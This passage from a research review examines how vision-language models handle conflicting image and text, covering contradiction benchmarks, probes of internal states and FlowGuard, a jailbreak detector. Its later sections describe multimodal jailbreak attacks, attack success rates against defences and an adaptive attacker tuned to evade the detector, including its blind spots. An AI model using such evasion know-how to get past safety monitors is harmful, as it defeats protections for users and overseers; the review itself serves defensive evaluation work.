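| Diagnosis | cancer becomes infection | 37.4% | 74.8% |
| Location | thalamus becomes basal ganglia | 20.5% | 61.6% |
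| Direction of a comparison | A > B becomes B > A | 21.4% | 48.2% |

The seventh kind changes how certain a diagnosis is. Its scores are all multiples of one sixth, so they may be based on only a few claims.

The broken wrist with the report "no fracture" is an example of the first and easiest kind. A report that places the fracture in the neighbouring bone would be harder to catch but could harm the patient just as much.

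Qwen2.5-VL rejected more false claims of every kind than InternVL3 did, but its accuracy over all medical claims was lower (71.3% compared with 76.8%), so it must also have rejected more true claims. InternVL3 scored higher largely because it accepted more claims, which makes it less suitable for detecting contradictions.

Ansari and colleagues also removed the figures. GPT-4o mini's medical score fell from 73.0% to 56.4%, but Qwen2.5-VL's fell only from 70.4% to 68.1%. Most of Qwen2.5-VL's success on medical claims therefore came from the caption and the wording of the claim. In general science, Qwen2.5-VL's score fell from 68.1% to 52.2%, so the figures mattered much more there.

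The labels are uncertain. When pairs of experts judged 200 claims without seeing the labels, they agreed on 79.6% of the general claims and 65.4% of the medical ones. When experts saw the medical labels first, they accepted 84.9% of them. The higher figure may mean that the labels are right and the task is hard, or that people tend to accept a label they have seen.

### Where more complicated comparisons fail

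Spotting a false product listing can require several observations at once. Tian, Si and colleagues (2025), in *CrossCheck-Bench*, used 14,690 questions about online shopping to find out which step fails. The team, mostly at ByteDance, took product pages and live sales videos and inserted contradictions such as a swapped price or brand. The questions have three levels:

- Level 1 tests a single skill, such as reading a brand name or comparing two logos.
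- Level 2 combines two or three skills, for example to decide whether two listings with pictures and titles offer the same product.
- Level 3 adds rules and the seller's intentions. One task asks whether a seller is using a well-known brand to advertise a product that the brand doesn't make.

Tian and colleagues report that accuracy falls steadily from level to level, but in their task scores it rises at level 2 and is lowest at level 3. GPT-4.1 averaged 77% on the six tasks of level 1, 85% on the four tasks of level 2 and 70% on the five tasks of level 3. Qwen2.5-VL 72B averaged 69%, 79% and 63%. Seven human experts averaged 93%, 95% and 88%, so the gap between people and models was widest at level 3.

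One level 3 task is to judge whether a seller has hidden a brand logo in a video. The answer is yes or no, and the nine open models scored between 50% and 54%, about what guessing would give if the correct answers are split evenly between the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66% and people scored 82%.

GPT-4.1 was right 98.1% of the time when deciding whether a brand sells the kind of product shown. When classifying how a seller uses a brand, it was right 74.7% of the time for product pages and 65.4% for videos. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to the additional skills that classification requires. The tasks also have different answer options and human scores, so some of the difference has other causes.

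### Does asking differently help?

The simplest change is to tell a model that the inputs may conflict. GPT-5's results on CLASH, which mentions this possibility, and GPT-5.1's on MMPCBench, which does not, suggest that a warning could help a great deal. But Qwen3-VL 8B chose the conflict option in only 7.1% of the CLASH cases, even though the instructions described it, and detected 53.3% of the flaws in MMPCBench without a warning. The two benchmarks use different images, questions and scoring rules, so isolating the effect of the warning would require running the same cases with and without it.

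A second approach is to instruct the model to examine each input separately before comparing them. Such instructions helped some models but not others in the tests by Palaskar and colleagues described in section 2. Those tests concerned danger rather than contradiction, so they are only indirect evidence.

Tian and colleagues compared several methods on tasks that need numbers, text from a particular part of the image, or rules. One method prompts the model to reason step by step, and another draws boxes around important regions of the image. In a third, the model answers and explains its answer, a program draws boxes around the things mentioned in the explanation, and the model answers again with the marked image and its earlier reasoning. For comparison, the team also trained models on 500 examples.

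| Method | Numbers | Text in a region | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 61.2% | 58.7% | 49.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 62.0% | 56.3% | 50.8% |
| Boxes in the image | 62.4% | 60.9% | 48.6% |
| Reasoning and boxes | 61.8% | 59.3% | 50.1% |
| Training on 500 examples | 63.5% | 60.2% | 49.5% |
| Revising a draft | 65.3% | 61.7% | 53.5% |

Revising a draft was the only method that improved all three results by at least three points. Step-by-step reasoning made reading worse, which Tian and colleagues attribute to invented steps. The revision method runs the model twice, so a second attempt without revision might produce part of the gain. Even with revision, the models answered only about half of the rule questions correctly.

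A program could also do the comparison by prompting the model for the cat's colour twice, once with only the photograph and once with only the caption, and flagging the pair if the answers differ. The caption cannot influence the first answer because it is absent from that prompt. Qwen3-VL 30B gave the answer that matched the image in 81.5% of the CLASH cases even when it was also given a false caption, so this method might catch most of the conflicts that the model failed to report. The program would still need a suitable question for each pair, whereas CLASH supplies one about exactly the detail that changed.

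### From single edits to real documents

Changing one word in a caption makes a good experiment. If a model answers correctly about a white cat but fails when the caption says "black", the changed word caused the failure. Researchers also know the correct answer and can compare conflicts about colour with those about number or location. A model that misses such a simple conflict even when the question points to it is unlikely to find the same conflict in a long report.

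Success on single edits is weaker evidence about real documents. The rules for creating CLASH exclude pairs of opposites such as "open" and "closed", and words such as "large" and "old". Real reports contain many of both, along with negations such as "no fracture". In a real mix-up, the report may describe another patient's scan, so that many details are wrong at once. That could be easier to notice than one changed word, or harder if both patients had similar injuries.

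A real document also contains many claims, and nobody knows in advance which one is false. The trained LLaVA model answered 8.8% of the questions about consistent captions incorrectly. If all those errors were false alarms, and errors on different claims were independent, a correct document with ten claims would trigger at least one false alarm with a probability of

1 − 0.912¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so about 60% of correct documents would raise an alarm. A benchmark that contains only contradictions cannot reveal this problem.

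*M2-Verify* and *CrossCheck-Bench* are closer to real use because they contain real figures and product pages, but their false claims and contradictions still come mostly from deliberate alterations. People make other kinds of errors, such as copying an old report and forgetting to update one sentence. A hospital could estimate how well a model finds such errors by running it on past reports that doctors later corrected, mixed with correct reports in their usual proportion. The estimate would leave out errors the doctors never found.

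## Can a contradiction be read from a model's internal states?

When a vision-language model answers a question without mentioning that the caption is false, its internal states may or may not contain evidence of the conflict between image and caption. If they do, someone with access to those states could flag the conflict even though the answer omits it. Researchers usually look for this evidence with linear probes.

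### How researchers train a probe

They run the model on image-text pairs with known labels and save its state at one layer and one position for each pair. A state *h* is a list of several thousand numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into the probability that the pair is contradictory:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose a state had only two entries, with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. The state (1.2, 0.4) gives a sum of 1.5 and a probability of 82%, while (0.1, 0.9) gives −1.2 and 23%. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to fit the labels and leaves the vision-language model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on new pairs, and often train one probe per layer to find where the signal is strongest.

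High probe accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the state's values can separate the labels. The information that separates them does not have to be about the contradiction. In section 2, a probe scored well even when a grey rectangle replaced the photograph, because the wording was enough to predict the label.

Accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Engine noise indicates how fast a car is going, but muffling the noise doesn't slow the car. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the answer changes.

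### Wrong captions

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, took photographs from five collections and gave each photograph a caption naming a randomly chosen wrong class, such as "A photo of a cat" for a picture of a dog. For one collection, of birds, the captions gave a wrong colour. The team then asked four 7-billion-parameter models what the image showed or what the caption said.

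The question always named the source to use, so a model could answer correctly by ignoring the other one. Accuracy was still lower in almost every case than when the model received only the requested source, and most wrong answers named the class from the other source. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost much more accuracy when they had to report the caption than when they had to report the image. Qwen2.5-VL reported the image correctly for 91.7% of the pairs from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, but for only 34.5% of those from CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images measure 32 × 32 pixels, which may be why the model relied on the caption.

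For Pascal VOC, probes recovered both the class in the image and the class in the caption with high accuracy after the early layers, whether the question asked about the image or the caption. The model's states still contained the requested information, so its loss does not explain this failure there.

The model might also fail to detect that the two sources disagree. To test this, Hua and colleagues trained probes to distinguish consistent from inconsistent pairs. Accuracy rose through the layers to nearly 100% in the last ones. It peaked later than probe accuracy for each source's class, which suggests that the model compares the classes after identifying them.

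Since the same class names appear in true and false captions, a probe can't get close to 100% accuracy from the caption alone. But a cat in place of a dog is a coarse contradiction, and a simple similarity score might also detect it. The result doesn't show that a probe would do as well on a caption such as "no fracture".

### How the states favour one source

The third explanation fitted the errors best. Hua and colleagues sorted the states into as many clusters as there were classes. The image dominates the representation if the states cluster by image class, and the caption dominates if they cluster by caption class. V-measure scores how well the clusters match a set of labels, from 0 to 1. The team subtracted the V-measure for the other source's labels from the V-measure for the requested source's labels.

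When Qwen2.5-VL had to report what the image showed, this difference was 0.57 for Pascal VOC and −0.28 for CIFAR-100, where its accuracy was only 31.4%. Across all combinations of model, dataset and requested source, the difference in the last layer correlated with accuracy at *r* = 0.94. The models tended to answer from whichever source organised their last-layer states.

A correlation can't show what causes the preference, so the team also intervened on attention heads. Each layer has many heads, which compute attention separately and add their results to the state. The team multiplied the output of one head at a time by a factor between −10 and 10. One head in Qwen2.5-VL, which the team calls a router head, promoted whichever source the question specified. Some other heads always promoted the image, and others always promoted the caption. The table shows the model's accuracy, in percent,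 with one head of each type amplified tenfold.

| Amplified head | Image, Pascal VOC | Image, CIFAR-10 | Caption, Pascal VOC | Caption, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 34.5 | 86.0 | 78.1 |
| Router head | 95.2 | 44.5 | 92.3 | 73.2 |
| Image head | 96.3 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| Caption head | 73.5 | 24.8 | 96.3 | 95.6 |

The team found these heads using 100 pairs from Pascal VOC, and the heads' effects mostly carried over to the other collections. Amplifying them also shifted the clusters towards the source they promoted. These heads therefore influence which source the model follows, but none of them makes the model report that the sources disagree. Even with the router head amplified, the model misreported more than half of the CIFAR-10 images.

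### Conflicts during long reasoning

Some models write out many steps of reasoning before they answer, so a conflict may affect one sentence and not the next. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, trained probes to find the affected places. They distinguish three sources: the image, the text, and the knowledge a model acquired in training. Any two of these can conflict, and the team collected items for each kind of conflict:

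- **Image against text:** about 1,000 photographs, each with a misleading description from a language model. One photograph shows a horse-drawn tram by the sea, while the description reports an electrical fire on a sightseeing bus.
- **Image against knowledge:** about 700 generated pictures that defy common sense, such as blue apples or a boat sailing on desert sand.
- **Text against knowledge:** about 800 questions followed by popular wrong answers, for example that a heart attack and a cardiac arrest are the same thing.

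R1-Onevision, Ocean-R1 and Llama-3.2V-11B-cot answered the questions. The first two derive from Qwen2.5-VL and have 28 layers, while the third has 40. GPT-5 split the 7,522 outputs into about 155,000 short claims and labelled each as supported or as one of the three conflicts. Three annotators checked a tenth of the labels and agreed closely with one another (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Between 4% and 7% of the tokens belonged to a conflict, depending on the model.

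The team trained a probe at every layer. The signal was strongest in layers 15 to 22 of the two smaller models and layers 30 to 39 of the larger one, so the main tests used layer 20 of each smaller model and layer 39 of the larger one. Each probe assigns four probabilities to a token, one for each of the three conflicts and one for "no conflict". The table gives the range of AUROCs across the three models. Each AUROC measures how well the probe separates one label from the other three.

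| Label | Strongest token in each claim | Every token |
|---|---|---|
| Image against text | 0.972–0.988 | 0.945–0.949 |
| Image against knowledge | 0.934–0.959 | 0.863–0.906 |
| Text against knowledge | 0.984–0.986 | 0.920–0.969 |
| No conflict | 0.932–0.950 | 0.817–0.887 |

The paper's headline range of 93.2% to 98.8% comes from the middle column. The paper reports in its text that both types of conflict involving the image scored lower, at 93.4% to 95.9%, but its detailed results show lower scores only for conflicts between image and knowledge. Conflicts between image and text scored about as high as those between text and knowledge.

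A non-linear probe with three hidden layers did about as well as the linear probe, so the linear probe misses little that the more complex one can detect. On the strongest-token measure, their averages over the four labels differed by less than 0.003 for each model, although single labels differed by up to 0.054.

The strongest-token scores are too optimistic for a live monitor. They take the highest probability that any token in a claim receives for the claim's correct label, so the evaluation has to know where each claim begins and ends. A monitor that reads one token after another has no such information, and the last column is closer to its situation. In one set of results for single tokens, the probe recognised 88.7% of the conflict-free tokens and 53.4% of the conflicting ones. If 5% of all tokens belong to a conflict, only about one flagged token in five is a real case:

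0.05 × 0.534 / (0.05 × 0.534 + 0.95 × 0.113) ≈ 0.20

The monitor would have to combine the signals from many tokens before raising an alarm.

The design of the data also helps the probes, because each kind of conflict comes from its own collection with its own prompt style. The questions about odd pictures, for instance, all require the same four reasoning steps. A probe can therefore tell the three conflicts apart by prompt style, without detecting any of them. This shortcut is less useful for the "no conflict" row, because all three collections contain conflict-free tokens, and that row has the lowest scores on single tokens.

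Every input in the study contains a conflict, so the results give no false alarm rate for consistent pairs. The team tested the probes on a held-out fifth of the same material, not on new kinds of data. A hospital could not infer from these figures how the probes would perform on X-rays and reports.

Another doubt is that the probe may partly detect false statements as the model writes them, which is useful but differs from finding a contradiction that the output conceals. GPT-5 assigned the labels by comparing the models' written output with the image, the prompt and a reference answer, so the conflicts were already visible in the text. In the tram example, the model had instructions to look for contradictions and wrote that the picture shows no electric bus. In the blue apples example, the model called the apples red, and the label marks that mistake.

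### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Tang and colleagues used their probe to influence the output. At each step, the system took the five most likely next tokens and computed the state each would produce. It then favoured tokens for which the probe predicted no conflict. For image-text conflicts in R1-Onevision, the share of tokens the probe flagged fell from 10% to 2%.

That drop is weak evidence because the same probe chose the tokens and measured the result. In a more informative, separate check, a language model compared the claims in the output with the more reliable source, and obvious errors fell by about 30%. This shows that the probe's score can help select better words, but not that the multimodal model itself relies on the signal.

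The team also tried shifting the state directly, from the average for conflicting tokens towards the average for conflict-free ones. The effects were small and mixed. In R1-Onevision, the share of flagged tokens fell from 10% to 7% for conflicts between image and text, but rose from 15% to 20% for conflicts between text and knowledge.

In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) tested more strictly how the information that can be read from a model's internal states differs from the information the model uses. They studied three models that accept sound, images and text. Each model answered each multiple-choice question twice, once with a recording as evidence and once with a matching image. The two answers differed for 23% to 70% of the questions, depending on the model and task.

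The team first trained a probe to predict which of the four answers the model would give. They then removed the three-dimensional subspace defined by the probe's weights from the states of both runs, and trained a second probe on what remained to predict whether the two answers would differ. This probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on agreeing and disagreeing items) of 66% to 73%, where chance is 50%, and most of the signal was in two directions.

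They then shifted the state along each set of directions by the same multiple of its usual spread:

*h* → *h* + α*B*δ

where *B* contains the directions, δ selects one of them and α sets the size of the shift. At the largest shift, 40 times the usual spread, moving the state along the answer directions changed 83% to 100% of the answers. Moving it along the disagreement directions changed at most 5%, no more than random directions did. In a check on 40 items, the second probe classified every shifted state as a disagreement, yet no answer changed.

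Shifts of this size push a state far outside its normal range, which makes the lack of an effect more striking. The two directions helped to predict disagreement, but the model's answer evidently did not depend on them. Cho and Park add that the directions may reflect how difficult or ambiguous a question is.

Their experiment compares two runs with equivalent evidence, whereas a model receives a false caption and the image together in a single run. Their probe also wouldn't be useful for flagging contradictions, because it needs the states from both runs, and by then anyone can compare the two answers directly.

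### Images that contradict learned knowledge

A picture can also conflict with what a model has learned about the world. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on such pictures, each paired with an unfinished sentence. In one, a wolf howls at the sun, and the sentence is "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. Across 436 such items, the model gave the word that fitted common knowledge the higher probability in only 27% of cases when the picture was included.

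The team estimated which word each attention head promoted by converting the head's output directly into scores for words, an approximate method known as the logit lens. A few heads, mostly in the final layers, strongly promoted either the word that matched the picture or the one that matched learned knowledge. The 20 heads that most promoted the picture's word directed about 60% of their attention to the picture, compared with just under 30% for the 20 that most promoted the word from learned knowledge.

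Changing the attention of these heads changed the answers. The team multiplied the picture heads' attention to the image by 1 − λ and the knowledge heads' attention to the text by 1 + λ. With a suitable λ, LLaVA-NeXT chose the common-sense word in 74% of cases, and with the opposite adjustment it did so in 16%. Adjusting 100 random heads had little effect. Reducing the picture heads' attention to the image left accuracy unchanged on POPE, which tests whether a model recognises which objects are present, so the model doesn't need these heads for ordinary object recognition.

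This conflict depends on what a particular model has learned, so another model might not have it. A consistency check looks for a different kind of conflict, in which a claim in the text contradicts the image. The completed sentence "The wolf is howling at the sun" describes the picture correctly, so a check should pass it.

A monitor that confuses image-text conflicts with image-knowledge conflicts would flag accurate captions of unusual pictures. This could matter in a hospital, where a correct report sometimes describes a very rare finding. Tang and colleagues' probes sometimes confused the two. When the team classified each whole R1-Onevision output by the kind of conflict the probe flagged most often, they misclassified 25.1% of the image-text conflicts as image-knowledge conflicts.

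### Attention maps and repeated answers

An attention map shows how strongly a model draws on each part of an image. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, presented by Mann, Xia and colleagues at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested whether a model is more reliable when its attention focuses on a small, relevant area than when it is scattered. Using three models and more than 50,000 samples, the paper measured how many clusters the attention formed, how widely it spread, and how the spread changed between layers. These measures had almost no correlation with whether an answer was correct, with coefficients as low as about 0.001.

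Agreement among repeated answers to the same question was a better guide to correctness, with a correlation of 0.429. When all the answers agreed, more than 90% were correct. The correlation is still moderate, since agreement accounts for about 18% of the variation in correctness (0.429² ≈ 0.18).

Mann and colleagues found that attention was still necessary for the models' performance. The attention of selected heads can also show where an oddity is, but not whether the model's answer is right. In a small test by Ortu and colleagues with 20 pictures, attention from Gemma3's picture heads was typically 4.4 times as high on the unusual object as on the background.

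Consistent answers can be misleading when the input contains a contradiction. If the caption describes a white cat as black, a model that always follows the caption will answer "black" every time, and the perfect agreement will make the wrong answer look reliable. Mann and colleagues measured correctness, so their result doesn't establish that disagreement between answers reveals a conflict between image and text.

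### Encoded but not reported

A model can encode a contradiction without reporting it, because its training may never have linked the internal signal to a statement such as "The caption is wrong". The consistency probes of Hua and colleagues support this explanation, especially alongside the low rates at which most models in section 5 reported conflicts. But the probe results and the reporting rates come from different models and tests. The near-perfect probe results were for Pascal VOC, where Qwen2.5-VL handled most conflicts well. The question there asked only what one source showed, so a model that correctly answered "a dog" had not been asked to mention the caption about a cat.

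A direct measurement would need both a probe's result and the model's answer for each input. Researchers could run a model on captions with and without a false detail, train a consistency probe on some of them, and test it on captions with new kinds of errors. The share of contradictions that the probe detects but that are missing from the model's answers would measure the gap.

If the gap is large, developers could train the model to report what it already encodes, or leave the model as it is and use a probe to flag contradictions. LLaVA-1.5-7b's improvement after training on CLASH examples is compatible with the first approach working, although the training may also have taught the model to make a comparison it didn't make before.

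### What a monitor needs

None of these studies tested a monitor in everyday use, but their methods show that one would have to read the model's states while the model runs. Operators can do this with open models on their own computers. Companies that offer a model only over the internet don't usually give customers these states, so the company itself would have to run the monitor. Comparing repeated answers doesn't require access to the states, but the model has to run several times.

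The probe takes almost no compute to run. For a 7B model in the study by Tang and colleagues, it needs 4 × 3,584 = 14,336 weights, plus four constants. Producing the labelled data takes much more work. The team trained the probes for each model on about 2,000 outputs with between 34,000 and 52,000 labelled claims. Using the probe to choose words also takes more compute than using it as an alarm, because the system has to compute a state for each of the five candidate tokens.

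A probe's weights also refer to particular entries at a particular layer of one model, so a probe trained on layer 20 of one model can't simply be reused on layer 39 of another. The team trained separate probes even for R1-Onevision and Ocean-R1, which have the same base model and number of layers. Further training can change what the entries represent, so an operator should test the probe again after every update and retrain it if its accuracy has dropped.

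The operator would also need consistent pairs from its own work to set the threshold. A hospital's pairs should include correct reports of rare findings and correct reports with negations.

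## Does checking how image and text combine stop attacks?

Yeon and colleagues presented FlowGuard at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They designed it for the attacks from section 2 that split a harmful intention between image and text. FlowGuard compares the probabilities a vision-language model assigns to its next token when given both the image and the text with those it assigns when given each alone. It needs no access to the model's internal states because it uses only these probabilities.

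### Three predictions for one request

FlowGuard runs the model three times and stops each run at the first token of the answer:

- The text-only run uses the user's text without the image and gives the probabilities *P*ₜ.
- The image-only run uses the image with a neutral prompt, "Describe this image", and gives *P*ᵥ.
- The joint run uses the image and the user's text together and gives *P*ₘ.

The first token often shows whether a model is about to refuse or comply, so the check can block a harmful answer before the model writes it. The wording of the neutral prompt hardly matters, since four alternatives changed the final score by at most 0.004.

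FlowGuard then computes four features:

*U*ᵥ = KL(*P*ₘ ‖ *P*ₜ)  (visual uniqueness)

*U*ₜ = KL(*P*ₘ ‖ *P*ᵥ)  (textual uniqueness)

*R* = 1 − JSD(*P*ₜ ‖ *P*ᵥ)  (redundancy)

*S* = [H(*P*ₜ) + H(*P*ᵥ)]/2 − H(*P*ₘ)  (synergy)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*Q*), measures how much *P* differs from *Q*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint and lies between 0 and 1. The entropy H(*P*) = −Σ *P* log₂ *P* is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

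Visual uniqueness is high when adding the image moves the prediction far from the text-only prediction, and textual uniqueness is high when adding the text moves it far from the image-only prediction. Redundancy is high when the two single-input predictions agree. Synergy is positive when the model is more certain with both inputs than it is on average with only one.

The names come from partial information decomposition, a theory of how two sources jointly provide information about a third quantity. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) describes the four parts of that decomposition as non-negative, but FlowGuard's synergy can be negative. Yeon and colleagues use stand-ins because the exact quantities would take too much computation.

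Suppose a model has only three possible first tokens. The text-only run gives them the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the image-only run gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The table shows the features for two joint predictions.

| Feature | Joint prediction (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | Joint prediction (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual uniqueness | 0.05 | 2.10 |
| Textual uniqueness | 0.18 | 2.02 |
| Redundancy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
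| Synergy | 0.47 | 0.12 |

In the first case, both inputs favour the first token and the joint run favours it even more. In the second, the joint run favours the third token, which neither input made likely on its own. Visual uniqueness is then

0.1 log₂(0.1/0.8) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.1) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.1) = −0.3 + 0 + 2.4 = 2.1 bits

Redundancy doesn't change, because its formula leaves out the joint prediction. Synergy falls, but it depends only on how certain the model is, not on which token it rates most likely. If the joint prediction were (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), synergy would be 0.47, the same as in the first case, while visual uniqueness would be 2.6 bits. The features therefore have to be used together.

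### Learning what is normal

FlowGuard learns only from harmless inputs. The team computed the four features for 10,000 photographs with ordinary questions from VQAv2, a standard dataset, and trained an Isolation Forest on them. Each of its 100 trees repeatedly picks a feature and a random cut-off and splits the data there. An unusual point is soon alone in its part of the data, while a typical point stays among its neighbours for many splits. The anomaly score is

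*s* = 2^(−*h*/*c*)

where *h* is the average number of splits that isolate the point and *c* is the average for random data of the same size. FlowGuard flags scores above 0.5. A point that takes half the usual number of splits scores 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, and triggers an alarm.

Training on known attacks generalised poorly. A small network trained on the four features, using attacks from one collection, reached an AUROC of 0.982 on that collection but only 0.612 and 0.558 on two others. The Isolation Forest scored between 0.878 and 0.915 on all three, and it worked about as well with 2,000 harmless training examples as with 5,000.

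### Attack success, false alarms and delay

The main test used LLaVA-1.5-7B and nine kinds of attack, three through the text, three through the image, and three through both. The table gives average attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests. The accuracy loss is an average over three sets of harmless questions, and the delay excludes the time the model takes to write its answer.

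| Defence | Plain harmful requests | Text attacks | Image attacks | Attacks through both | Accuracy loss (points) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 54.6% | 63.7% | 92.6% | – | – |
| CIDER | 32.6% | 49.0% | 13.2% | 23.0% | 10.4 | 8.5 s |
| MirrorCheck | 31.9% | 48.8% | 14.6% | 24.7% | 9.0 | 4.5 s |
| ECSO | 10.4% | 52.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 4.0 | not given |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 13.5% | 3.0 | 2.3 s |
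| FlowGuard | 3.2% | 11.7% | 6.6% | 8.7% | 2.4 | 1.3 s |

CIDER and MirrorCheck (section 2) look for manipulated images, so their weakness against text attacks is expected. CIDER also reduced accuracy on blurred or badly framed photographs taken by blind people from 56.2% to 35.2%, and MirrorCheck reduced it to 38.1%. ECSO has the model judge its own answer and, if the answer seems harmful, answer again using a description in place of the image. Llama Guard 4 is a separate model that compares a request with a fixed list of hazards. It stopped text attacks better than FlowGuard did, but it refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous.

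FlowGuard's advantage was larger on attacks built on VLSU, the collection in which the combination of image and text can be dangerous. There, 17.5% to 28.4% of the attacks that used both inputs succeeded against Llama Guard 4, compared with 8.4% to 8.9% against FlowGuard.

FlowGuard is still weakest against text attacks, which succeed up to 14.2% of the time. This fits its design, because adding an irrelevant photograph may change little if the text alone already leads the model to a harmful answer. The same pattern appears in harmless requests that don't depend on the image. Yeon and colleagues recommend combining FlowGuard with a defence made for text.

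They report an overall AUROC of 0.942 and a false alarm rate of 2.4%. The false alarm rate may be slightly too low. A false alarm lowers accuracy only if the model would have answered correctly, yet the average accuracy loss was also 2.4 points. Both figures can be right only if the model would have answered nearly every flagged question correctly. If the flagged questions were typical, the accuracy losses would imply a false alarm rate between 3% and 4%.

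FlowGuard was also tested on a 70-billion-parameter model, where the nine attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time on average, and on GPT-4.1-mini, where they succeeded 10.4% of the time. On GPT-4.1-mini, it received only the 20 most likely tokens and their probabilities. The published results don't include attack success rates without FlowGuard for either model, so they don't show how many attacks it stopped.

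### Which signal does the work?

Using fused states is not enough by itself to stop attacks. For comparison, the team trained the same kind of anomaly detector on the final-layer states of the joint run. Attacks through both inputs still succeeded 48.9% of the time, and accuracy on harmless questions fell by 16.5 points. One likely reason is that most of a state's thousands of entries reflect the topic or the wording. An Isolation Forest picks entries at random, so few of its splits use the ones that help detect attacks.

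Other detectors use such states much more effectively. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) took states from layer 16, in the middle of LLaVA, and measured each input's distance from the average for harmless inputs, relative to the usual spread in each direction. This detector was trained on only 414 harmless inputs and reached an AUROC of 0.994.

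That test was easier because the harmless test inputs came from the same collection as the training inputs, while the attacks came from other collections. A detector could score well by recognising the collection. The paper warns that detectors trained only on harmless inputs tend to mistake unfamiliar harmless requests for attacks, and proposes also comparing each input with harmful examples. FlowGuard's tests partly address this concern, since two of its three harmless test sets differ from its training data.

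Agreement between the inputs is not a sign of safety either. Redundancy alone had an AUROC of about 0.32 on VLSU, so a detector that treated low agreement as suspicious would do worse than guessing. In the example from section 2, the danger comes from how well a rooftop photograph and a remark about falling fit together.

Redundancy also depends on things unrelated to safety. The model has to describe the image in the image-only run, but may have to give a colour or a number in the text-only run, so the two answers will often begin with different words even when the question is harmless.

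Synergy was the most useful feature, with an AUROC above 0.88 on each of the three attack collections. Removing it from the full detector lowered the AUROC by 0.125 on one collection and 0.110 on VLSU. The benefit comes from comparing the runs, because a detector that used only the entropy of a single prediction let 58.7% of attacks succeed and wrongly flagged 13.8% of harmless inputs.

These results cover only attacks. The tests don't include harmless users whose text contradicts their image, such as someone who attaches a report saying "no fracture" to an X-ray of a broken wrist. FlowGuard might flag that pair as unusual, or it might pass it because the model begins its answer with the same word in every run.

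### A threshold table that doesn't add up

Operators can make FlowGuard stricter by lowering its threshold. Yeon and colleagues tried five fixed thresholds and the automatic one, which is a score of 0.5. The table orders them by false alarm rate.

| Setting | False alarms | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 0.005 | 0.6% | 12.9% |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 11.4% |
| Automatic | 2.4% | 8.2% |
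| 0.05 | 5.2% | 9.5% |
| 0.10 | 9.8% | 7.8% |

A lower threshold flags everything that a higher one flags, and usually more, so attack success should not rise as false alarms increase. Yet it rises from 8.2% at the automatic setting to 9.5% at 0.05. Yeon and colleagues credit the automatic setting with a better trade-off, but choosing a threshold can't improve the scores. The rows may come from separately trained forests or different data, or one of them may be wrong. Judging by the neighbouring rows, the success rate at 2.4% false alarms would be about 11%, so FlowGuard would still stop most attacks.

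### An attacker who knows the detector

Yeon and colleagues tested whether an attacker with full knowledge of FlowGuard and the model could evade the check. The attacker tried to get a harmful answer while keeping the four features close to their harmless average. The table shows the results as the attacker put more weight on evasion.

| Weight on evasion | Attack success | Anomaly score | AUROC |
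|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.962 |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.918 |
| 1 | 42.1% | 0.61 | 0.781 |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.48 | 0.518 |

Yeon and colleagues conclude that an attack cannot both succeed and evade detection. At the highest weight, the attacks evade the detector but rarely work. The middle setting is less reassuring. The success rates in this table apparently count harmful answers before FlowGuard blocks anything, since 94.5% would otherwise contradict the main results. So 42% is not the share of attacks that got past the detector, which the published figures don't give.

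The AUROC does set a limit, though. If a detector catches a share *t* of the attacks at a false alarm rate *f*, it catches at least that share at every higher false alarm rate, so its AUROC is at least *t*(1 − *f*). With an AUROC of 0.781 and 2.4% false alarms on the same harmless inputs,

*t* ≤ 0.781 / (1 − 0.024) ≈ 0.80

At least a fifth of the attacks at the middle setting would therefore pass the check. If these succeeded as often as the rest, at least 8% of all attempts would pass and produce a harmful answer. The true figure could be much higher.

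The test was also easier on FlowGuard than it might have been. The attacker can't compute gradients through an Isolation Forest, so the attack minimised the distance from the harmless average as a stand-in for the anomaly score. But an input only needs a score below 0.5 to evade detection, and many points far from the average may have one. The team tried only four weights, none of them between 1 and 10, where the anomaly score drops below the threshold.

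In a second test, the image and the text each pushed the model towards the same opening words of a compliant answer. Without a defence, 86.4% of 200 attempts succeeded, and with FlowGuard 11.2% did. Average synergy was −0.31 for the attacks, compared with +0.42 for matching harmless inputs. The image and text made the same token most likely, but the probabilities of the other tokens still made the attack detectable. The attacker did not try to evade FlowGuard, so the result is little evidence of how well it works against attackers who do.

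FlowGuard could also miss an attack that affects the answer only after the first token. Monitoring three tokens caught 2.1% of the attacks that had evaded the first check, but it raised the delay from 1.3 to 3.9 seconds.

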